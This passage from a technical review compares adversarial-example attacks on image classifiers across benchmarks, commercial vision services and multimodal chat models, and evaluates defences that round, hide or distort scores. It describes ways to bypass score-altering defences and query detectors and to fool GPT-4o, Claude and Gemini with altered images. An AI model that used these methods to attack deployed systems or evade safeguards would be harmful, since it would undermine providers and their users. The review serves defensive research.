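*BlackboxBench* found a similar problem with attacks that use momentum, including CWA. These attacks did best with exactly ten steps and got worse with more, while most other attacks levelled off at around 50. Resetting CWA's momentum every few steps largely fixed this. Running every attack for the same number of steps therefore favours some attacks, whatever the number.

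### A stronger starting point changes the ranking

Li and colleagues' benchmark, TA-Bench, tests transfer between ten networks, five of them convolutional, on 5,000 images that all ten classify correctly. Attacks run for 100 steps and may change each pixel value by at most 8 levels. The ordinary iterated attack left the targets with an average accuracy of 91.6%. Li and colleagues cut this to 42.4% by combining older techniques: random noise, resizing, shifting the image, dropping patches of the perturbation, and a form of momentum.

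Most papers on newer attacks add an idea to a basic iterated attack and report the gain. The next table shows how four such ideas, all of which change the surrogate, perform when added to a stronger attack. The surrogate is a ResNet-50, and lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Change to the surrogate | Targets' accuracy, basic attack | Targets' accuracy, combined techniques |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 35.7% |
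| Adversarial training (RFA) | 47.5% | 43.0% |
| Fine-tuning to move images away from the training distribution (DRA) | 48.6% | 51.1% |
| Saving versions during further training (LGV) | 74.8% | 31.8% |
| Bayesian sampling | 63.4% | 27.1% |

RFA and DRA are the two best additions to the basic attack, but also the only two that weaken the stronger attack. Attacks that change how the gradient is computed showed a similar pattern. NAA, the best of these with the basic attack, cut average accuracy from 91.6% to 72.7%, but with the combined techniques average accuracy was 42.6%, no better than without NAA.

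The perturbation budget may also lower DRA's success here. *BlackboxBench* found that DRA's success drops more than that of most attacks when the budget is small. Wang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 levels, and DRA had the highest average success of the attacks they tested that modify the surrogate or its gradients.

TA-Bench also gives further evidence that a surrogate's architecture alone doesn't determine how well attacks transfer. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B have the same architecture but were trained differently. When an attack designed for transformers was added to the combined techniques, the other networks' average accuracy was 35.9% with ViT-B as the surrogate, 24.7% with BEiT-B and 18.6% with DeiT-B.

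### The 2026 ensemble results

Wang and colleagues review more than 100 transfer attacks and re-run most of them on 1,000 ImageNet images, with pixel changes of up to 16 levels. Untargeted attacks run for ten steps. Ten of the 21 gradient-based attacks they list after variance tuning transferred less well than it did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the newer attacks because variance tuning computes 20 gradients at each step.

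The ensemble attacks use ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3 as surrogates. Wang and colleagues report overall averages across 13 systems: these four, four other ordinary networks (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) and five defences. Almost any attack fools its own surrogates, so including them hides differences in transfer. The last three columns below, which aren't in the paper, average each group separately.

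| Untargeted success (%) | All 13 | Surrogates | Held-out ordinary networks | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 66.8 | 99.7 | 54.4 | 50.4 |
| AdaEA (adaptive weights) | 67.1 | 99.6 | 54.1 | 51.5 |
| SVRE (variance reduction) | 66.2 | 99.6 | 54.2 | 49.2 |
| SMER (weights set by reinforcement learning) | 65.3 | 96.0 | 55.3 | 48.7 |
| CWA (common weakness) | 59.7 | 96.8 | 39.7 | 46.0 |
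| Bayesian sampling | 74.1 | 98.9 | 71.0 | 56.6 |
| LGV | 58.8 | 91.3 | 44.6 | 44.1 |
| Ghost networks | 43.9 | 74.7 | 24.7 | 34.5 |

Wang and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that equal weights are suboptimal and that AdaEA, SVRE, CWA and SMER outperform a plain average. On the held-out ordinary networks, three of the four are within a point of the plain average and CWA is almost 15 points below it. Across all 13 systems, AdaEA's lead is 0.3 points. With 1,000 images, a single rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 points. Testing every attack on the same images makes comparisons more precise, but gaps of a point or less wouldn't matter to an attacker.

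Bayesian sampling is the only attack with a clear lead, nearly 17 points on the held-out networks. It gains from having different surrogates. It weights its sampled models equally, so its success isn't evidence against equal weights.

The ghost networks attack may have started from fewer than four surrogate networks. According to the paper, every attack used all four, but ghost networks fooled VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3 on only 77%, 71% and 52% of images, which are more like transfer rates from ResNet-50 alone. Bayesian sampling and LGV can also work from a single network. If they did so here, the "surrogates" column mixes transfer with white-box success for all three attacks.

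CWA's poor result is harder to judge. It failed on 13% of images against ResNet-50, one of its own surrogates, which suggests the settings didn't suit it. In Yang and colleagues' tests, which also used four surrogates and a limit of 16 levels, CWA matched the plain average, and SVRE beat it by 7 points. Results from two re-runs of the same methods can evidently differ as much as those in the original papers.

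The defence averages count any wrong label as a success, including on images that the system would have misclassified without an attack. Such images probably account for much of the measured success against the adversarially trained network, where even the basic iterated attack from one ResNet-50 scored 39.7% and the eight ensemble attacks scored between 41.6% and 48.6%.

### Targeted ensembles

In the targeted tests, which ran for 300 steps, including the surrogates distorts the ranking even more.

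| Targeted success (%) | All 13 | Surrogates | Held-out ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASD-WS | 42.2 | 79.6 | 38.0 |
| Bayesian sampling | 40.5 | 76.6 | 40.7 |
| Plain average | 26.2 | 84.7 | 0.6 |
| RFCoA | 24.8 | 75.7 | 4.9 |
| SVRE | 9.6 | 22.3 | 3.9 |
| AdaEA | 8.0 | 25.9 | 0.0 |

On the overall average, the plain ensemble succeeds nearly three times as often as SVRE, but on the held-out ordinary networks SVRE succeeds about six times as often, though both rates are very low. SASD-WS, which retrains its surrogates to have a flatter loss, has the highest overall average but falls slightly behind Bayesian sampling on the held-out ordinary networks. Neither of these two methods often produces the chosen label against the defences, except against one that uses a trained network to remove adversarial noise.

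SVRE and AdaEA rarely produced the target label even on their own surrogates, to which they have white-box access. A targeted attack that fails under those conditions has a problem with its optimisation, so these rows are weak evidence of how well the two methods combine gradients.

The plain ensemble's 0.6% is also far below what ensembles can do. It used momentum for 300 steps, which *BlackboxBench* gives reason to avoid, and it didn't resize or otherwise transform the image. In the same benchmark, L2T, an attack that learns which image transformations to apply at each step, produced the chosen label on the same four held-out networks 73.7% of the time on average, with only ResNet-50 as a surrogate. Wang and colleagues warn against ranking attacks across categories because an attacker can combine them. For example, an ensemble attack that also transformed the image might do better than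 either method alone.

*BlackboxBench* tested 98 pairs of untargeted transfer attacks. The best pair combined SIA, which transforms separate blocks of the image, with a plain average of the surrogates' logits, and succeeded on 78.5% of images. Replacing the plain average with CWA, a more elaborate way of combining surrogates, gave 77.1%.

### Do a few queries improve an ensemble?

*TransferBench*, by Brau, Pintor and colleagues, re-ran attacks that build examples on an ensemble and refine them with a few queries, including BASES, GFCS and Suya's hybrid attack. It compared them with an attack that uses a plain average of the ensemble and queries the target only to check whether an example has worked. This baseline is close to the control that the BASES experiments lacked.

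Adjusting the attack after each reply did not beat the plain average in any of the 17 settings. This supports the suspicion that BASES succeeds more because of its surrogates and extra steps than because of its search over weights. Success was high when the surrogates resembled the target and fell sharply when they came from other families. Brau and colleagues also show that the attacks had very different resources in the original tests, from three surrogates for some to 20 for BASES.

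The *TransferBench* result is consistent with *BlackboxBench*, where surrogate-assisted attacks lead. *BlackboxBench* compares these attacks mainly with attacks that have no surrogates, while *TransferBench* compares them with a simpler use of the same surrogates. Queries may still be useful in general, because a score-only search can run thousands of them on an image that fails to transfer.

### Tuning, surrogates and data

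A common setting isn't equally good for every attack. *RobustBlack* (2024), a benchmark of black-box attacks on defended models, keeps most settings at the code's defaults. This is easy to reproduce, but a default chosen for one budget or set of surrogates may be wrong for another. Li and colleagues instead tuned each attack on 500 separate images. They tuned against the same networks used in the main test, which a real attacker couldn't do, but most of their conclusions held on 15 other networks. They left the settings of the combined techniques at their defaults because there were too many combinations to search.

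Plain and adaptive averaging performed equally well with four surrogates, but this may not hold for larger ensembles. When Liu and colleagues tested up to 64 surrogates, the plain momentum attack fell well behind CWA and SVRE as gradients began to cancel out.

Most benchmarks also use only undefended surrogates. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) models the choice of attack as a game in which the attacker can also pick a defended surrogate. The expected loss of accuracy rose by 12.58 percentage points on CIFAR-10 (3.73 times the loss with only undefended surrogates) and 4.22 points on ImageNet (2.15 times). A defence that looks strong in the usual benchmarks may therefore be weaker against an attacker who has guessed how the target was trained.

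The benchmarks mostly give the attacker the target's training data or a model trained on it. Suya and colleagues found that none of the attacks they surveyed was designed for an attacker who has plenty of images, but only from a different source than the target's training data.

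## Tests on commercial services and on defences that restrict scores

The benchmarks all used networks that anyone can download. Commercial services keep their networks private, use their own labels and usually return several for each picture, so researchers have to decide what counts as a successful attack.

### Clarifai in 2016

Liu and colleagues followed their ImageNet experiment with a test on Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. They first submitted their 100 original images and judged that Clarifai labelled them all correctly. They then submitted 400 adversarial versions, 200 built on VGG-16 alone and 200 on the four-network ensemble that left out ResNet-152. Half of each set was untargeted and half targeted.

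Most of the untargeted images fooled Clarifai. Of the targeted images, 57% of those built on VGG-16 and 76% of those built on the ensemble received labels unrelated to their true content. Clarifai returned labels close to the target label for 2% of the VGG-16 images and 18% of the ensemble images. For example, it labelled a picture of a dog sled, altered with "rose hip" as the target, as cherry, branch, fruit, food and season.

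The researchers judged all of these results themselves, by eye. The published examples list each image's rarest labels first, not its most confident ones, which may make the matches look closer than they were. They ran no noise control on Clarifai, so ordinary damage to the images may account for part of the 57% and 76%. The ensemble images also had larger changes than the VGG-16 images.

The rise from 2% to 18% is better evidence that ensembles help, because neither noise nor larger changes had helped much to produce a chosen label on the local networks. Transfer to Clarifai was still weaker than in the laboratory, where the held-out ResNet-152 gave the exact chosen label for 38% of the same ensemble images.

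### Score-only attacks on Google Cloud Vision

Ilyas and colleagues used their NES attack on Google Cloud Vision in 2018. They started from a photograph of a dog and gradually turned it into a picture of skiers while keeping "dog" among the returned labels. The final image looked like the skiers, but the service gave "dog" a score of 91%. It also returned "snow" at 84% and "winter" at 67%, which correctly described much of the scene. This was a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate, and it used twice the perturbation budget of their main tests.

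In 2019, Guo and colleagues tested SimBA on Google's image-labelling service with 50 random images. SimBA lowered the highest score among the image's original top three labels, and an attack succeeded if it removed all three. About 70% of attacks succeeded after 5,000 queries, compared with 25% for a label-only attack. With 50 images, the margin of error on the 70% is about 13 points. At Google's price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries, 5,000 queries cost $7.50 per image.

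Removing three labels is easier than making the service's labels wrong, because the service could replace each one with a close synonym. In the paper's main example, the service labels an altered picture of camera equipment "weapon" and "gun" at 94%, but it had already given the original picture "gun" at 61% and "weapon" at 53%.

Transfer attacks have also worked on this service. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022), which introduced DRA, used a single ResNet-50 to make pictures of a hamster and an arctic fox that Google labelled as corn.

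### What the services returned

Ilyas and colleagues describe three kinds of output that commercial services gave in 2018. Clarifai's detector for explicit images returned the probability that an image was explicit. Google Cloud Vision returned up to ten labels with confidence scores that didn't add up to one. Google Photos showed labels without scores.

The precision of the scores also matters, because a search relies on detecting small changes in them. Screenshots of Google's demonstration page from 2018 and 2019 show whole percentages, and examples from Amazon's Rekognition service in 2022 show one decimal place. The programming interfaces may have returned more digits, and the services may have changed since then.

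### Four cloud services and 180 attack settings

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, ran a much larger test of transfer attacks on Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun. They combined different surrogates, training methods and nine attack algorithms into 180 settings. They applied each setting to 200 photographs per task, which gave 36,000 adversarial images to test against object recognition and 36,000 against gender classification. They trained the object surrogates on only about 4,000 photographs of ten classes, as an attacker with few resources might.

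To judge the replies, they wrote a dictionary that linked each of the ten classes to the labels each service used for it. They ignored labels with scores below 50% on Google and Amazon and below 10% on the other two. An image counted as misclassified if none of the remaining labels fitted the true class, and as matched if one of them fitted the class the surrogate had predicted. The table shows the averages for the ResNet surrogates.

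| Service | Misclassified | Matched the surrogate's label |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% |

These rates count every image sent, including those the service would have misclassified without an attack. Aliyun's second rate is higher than its first because one reply can contain both the right label and the surrogate's label. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these results, which depend on ten classes and a hand-made dictionary.

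They use the results to question several laboratory findings. An earlier comparison of 18 networks found that VGG networks were the best surrogates, but no architecture was clearly best against the cloud services. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler surrogates transfer better, but here the number of layers made almost no difference for object classification and had an irregular effect for gender classification. These results only partly conflict, because Demontis and colleagues measured complexity by how much the loss varies, not by the number of layers.

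Mao and colleagues also say that their matching rates contradict Liu and colleagues' 2016 finding that targeted examples almost never transfer from a single surrogate. But they accepted whatever class the surrogate ended up with, which is an easier goal than the distant class Liu and colleagues picked in advance. Mao and colleagues' average rates of 3% to 10% are also not far above the 2016 maximum of 4%.

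As in laboratory tests, single-step attacks transferred better than iterated ones, and attacks that search for the smallest possible change did worst. The size of the changes may explain much of this. A single gradient-sign step makes the largest $L_2$ change that an $L_\infty$ limit allows, and Mao and colleagues found that success followed the $L_2$ size of a change much more closely than its $L_\infty$ size.

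For objects, the choice of service accounted for about 65% of the variation in misclassification rates. Adding the choice of attack brought this to about 90%. The surrogate's training mattered very little, and adversarial training raised the misclassification rate by only 1 percentage point. Springer and colleagues had found much larger gains from slightly robust surrogates, but they trained theirs on all of ImageNet.

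### Commercial multimodal models

The team that found the logarithmic rise in success with ensemble size, also led by a Liu, tested several commercial multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary text. They again used their 12 CLIP-style encoders as surrogates. GPT judged the models' descriptions, and any description that mentioned the chosen object counted as a success. The averages below are over five objects and don't appear in the paper.

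| Model | Average success, 8 levels | Average success, 16 levels | Range across objects, 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 86% | 52–99% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 86% | 55–99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 73% | 42–91% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32% | 78% | 50–92% |

The paper's headline figure of over 90% on GPT-4o is correct for cats, ships and birds, but only with the larger limit on changes to the picture. Liu and colleagues write that as the limit grows to 16 levels and beyond, the original picture loses its influence and the attack becomes a form of image generation. They also found that the changes look more like the chosen object as the ensemble grows. If an altered picture contains a faint but visible cat, a model that mentions a cat has not clearly made a mistake. Asking people to describe the same pictures would show how often this happens.

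Other teams judge success differently, which makes their rates hard to compare. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports two measures for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2-VL, using 100 images and a ResNet-50 surrogate. In the first, the model answers a yes-or-no question about the picture, and "no" counts as success. In the second, the model names the main object in its own words, and Claude 3.5 decides whether the answer fits the true label. Both measure untargeted success, which is easier to achieve than making a model name a chosen object.

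Several papers have tested newer models:

- *One Attack to Fool Them All* cites a 2025 attack that its authors reported as succeeding more than 90% of the time on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.
- *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4. Its attack did better than earlier ones on all three when every attack used several surrogates and random resizing.
- *A Second Look at Transferable Vision-Language Attack Pipeline* (2026) asked small OpenAI models whether a picture and a caption matched. An existing attack called SGA succeeded on 69% of pairs with both GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini, but on only 33% with GPT-5 nano and 47% with GPT-5 mini.
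- *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) covers 24 models, ten of them leading commercial ones. It reports a much higher average success rate than earlier attacks, which it attributes to using more than the surrogate's final layer.
- *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows pictures that its researchers submitted in October through ordinary chat pages. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered pizza in terms of elephants.

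The GPT-5 results suggest that newer models can be harder to fool, but the attack in that test altered the captions as well as the pictures, and changing a caption can make it actually wrong. The October examples show that transfer still worked on some 2026 models. But they were selected because they succeeded, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have also released stronger models since.

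### Rounding and hiding scores

The simplest defence is to report fewer digits. If a two-class classifier reports whole percentages, its score drops from 51% to 50% when the logit margin falls by about 0.04, but the margin must fall by about 0.7 for the score to drop from 99% to 98%. Any margin above 5.3 appears as 100%. Rounding therefore hides the most information when the classifier is confident, as it usually is at the start of an attack. Ordinary users lose very little, but an attacker can still learn from changes large enough to alter the rounded score.

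Attacks still work when a classifier hides its scores and returns only the label, and an attacker can rebuild a rough score from the labels. Ilyas and colleagues did this by submitting many slightly noisy copies of an image and measuring how highly the target label ranked on average.

Attacks that see only the label need many more queries. In Guo and colleagues' comparison on ResNet-50, three label-only attacks averaged between 30,000 and 123,407 queries, 18 to 74 times as many as SimBA. At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the median targeted attack by Ilyas and colleagues would cost about $17 per image with all the scores, $74 with only the top score and $4,050 with only the label. Hiding scores can make an attack too expensive for many purposes, but the adversarial examples still exist, and later label-only attacks need fewer queries.

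### Altering the scores

A service can also return misleading scores while leaving the predicted label alone. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022), or AAA, does this by changing the margin that an attacker sees. As Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, describe it, the simplest version turns a true margin $m$ into

$$m' = 2\left\lfloor \frac{m}{\tau} \right\rfloor \tau + \tau - m$$

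where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ means rounding down and $\tau$ is the length of each interval, 6 by default. A true margin of 5 appears as 1, and a true margin of 4 appears as 2. An attacker who brings the margin down from 5 to 4 therefore sees it go up and discards the change.

An attacker who knows about the defence can get around it by searching in the opposite direction. A second version, AAA-sine, mixes rising and falling stretches to prevent this. Two teams independently found that an attacker can get past it by reversing direction whenever the search stalls. In *Random Logit Scaling*, this tactic raised the Square Attack's success rate against a CIFAR-10 network from 45.8% to 81.4%, though the successful attacks then averaged 2,946 queries instead of 115.

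*Random Logit Scaling* itself proposes multiplying all the logits in each reply by a new random number $s$, which changes the ratio between two classes' probabilities to

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^{s}$$

If one class is 7.4 times as likely as another, $s$ = 0.5 makes the ratio 2.7, and $s$ = 10 makes it about 490 million.

With $s$ between 0.5 and 10, the Square Attack's success rate on the CIFAR-10 network fell from 100% to 60%, and with $s$ up to 1,000 it fell to 43%. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, it fell to 60% and 49%. The true reduction may be smaller, because a repeat with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images gave success rates of 69% and 53%. These are about 10 points higher than in the main test, which used 1,000 images, and the difference is too large to be sampling error.

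Random scaling doesn't change the predicted labels, so accuracy stays the same. Adding random noise to the input, a rival defence, reduced accuracy by between 0.1 and 4 points. However, random scaling makes the confidence scores less reliable. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrow range and 4.5% with the wide one, while AAA-sine reduced it to 2.2%. With $s$ up to 1,000, nearly every prediction appears as 100% certain, so the scores add almost no information to the labels.

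An attacker can submit the same image several times and average the replies. Averaging ten replies raised success from 40% to 55% against the narrow range and from 36% to 43% against the wide one. Against the weaker of two levels of input noise, it raised success from 57% to 83%. These tests don't cover every weakness of random scaling, because averaging doesn't exploit the fact that $s$ is the same for every class within a reply and therefore cancels out of some comparisons between classes.

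### The Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues designed the Dashed Line Defense to mislead attackers whichever direction they search in. It divides the true margin into intervals of length $\tau$ and each interval into many thin slices. As the true margin rises, the displayed margin rises in every other slice and falls in the slices between. The table gives some values from their formula with their settings.

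| True margin | Displayed margin |
|---|---|
| 5.2 | 0.24 |
| 2.9 | 3.83 |
| 2.8 | 0.96 |
| 1.9 | 1.23 |
| 1.0 | 2.50 |

An attacker who moves from 2.9 to 2.8 sees a big improvement and keeps the change. After that, real progress to 1.9 or 1.0 looks worse, and going back to 5.2 looks better.

Fu and colleagues tested the defences with the Square Attack, using 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images and up to 2,500 queries per image. They tried the ordinary search, one that reverses direction when it stalls, and two that sometimes accept worse images. The table shows a WideResNet-50's accuracy.

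| Defence | No attack | Ordinary search | Lowest of the four searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Input noise (stronger level) | 95.8% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| AAA, simplest version | 100% | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| AAA-sine | 100% | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 100% | 72.3% | 60.9% |

The Dashed Line Defense had the highest worst-case accuracy on all three networks tested. But the most effective attack against it, a search that accepts worse images often at first and less often later, is weak in general. It left even the undefended network with 58.1% accuracy, only slightly below the 60.9% with the defence. An attack designed for this defence might lower accuracy much further, so 60.9% is not a reliable lower limit.

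The paper also calls this result a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. That isn't right for two of the three networks, where the simplest version of AAA gave slightly higher accuracy against the search that accepts worse images. A defender who expected that search would switch to the simplest version.

A theorem in the paper limits the ordinary search's chance of success even with unlimited queries. If no single step changes the margin by more than $\epsilon$, and a proportion $p$ of the slices are rising ones, the chance is at most

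$$p^{\lfloor (\tau - \epsilon)/\epsilon \rfloor}$$

With $\tau$ = 6, $p$ = 0.5 and $\epsilon$ = 1, that is about 3%. The measured success rate on the WideResNet was 28%, so the theorem's conditions can't have held for these values. Either single steps often changed the margin by more than 2, or many images started with a margin below 6.

The defence can also badly distort confidence scores. With two classes, a true margin just below 6 corresponds to a probability of about 99.7%, but the service could report about 50%. That would be a problem for users, such as hospitals, who rely on the score to decide which cases need a second look.

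### Detecting runs of similar queries

A query attack sends many nearly identical images, so a provider can look for similar queries. Detectors such as Blacklight store compact fingerprints of recent queries and flag new queries whose fingerprints overlap too much with earlier ones. The classifier's accuracy on unflagged images doesn't change, but a detector may flag innocent users, such as someone uploading consecutive frames of a video.

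Detection works well alongside altered scores, because an attacker who averages replies has to submit the same image repeatedly. It should also catch most label-only attacks, which need the most queries. As Fu and colleagues point out, detection forces attackers to use fewer queries. Attacks that use surrogates already do this, and GFCS and BASES often needed only a handful, which gives a detector little evidence. An attacker might also spread queries over several accounts, so a provider would need to compare queries between users.

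A pure transfer attack avoids all of these defences because it doesn't use the scores, and the attacker may need to submit only one image. The Clarifai images and the pictures that fooled GPT-4o worked this way, and the multimodal models returned only text, so there were no class scores to hide. To stop such an attack, the provider has to make the model itself resist altered images, usually through adversarial training, which takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.
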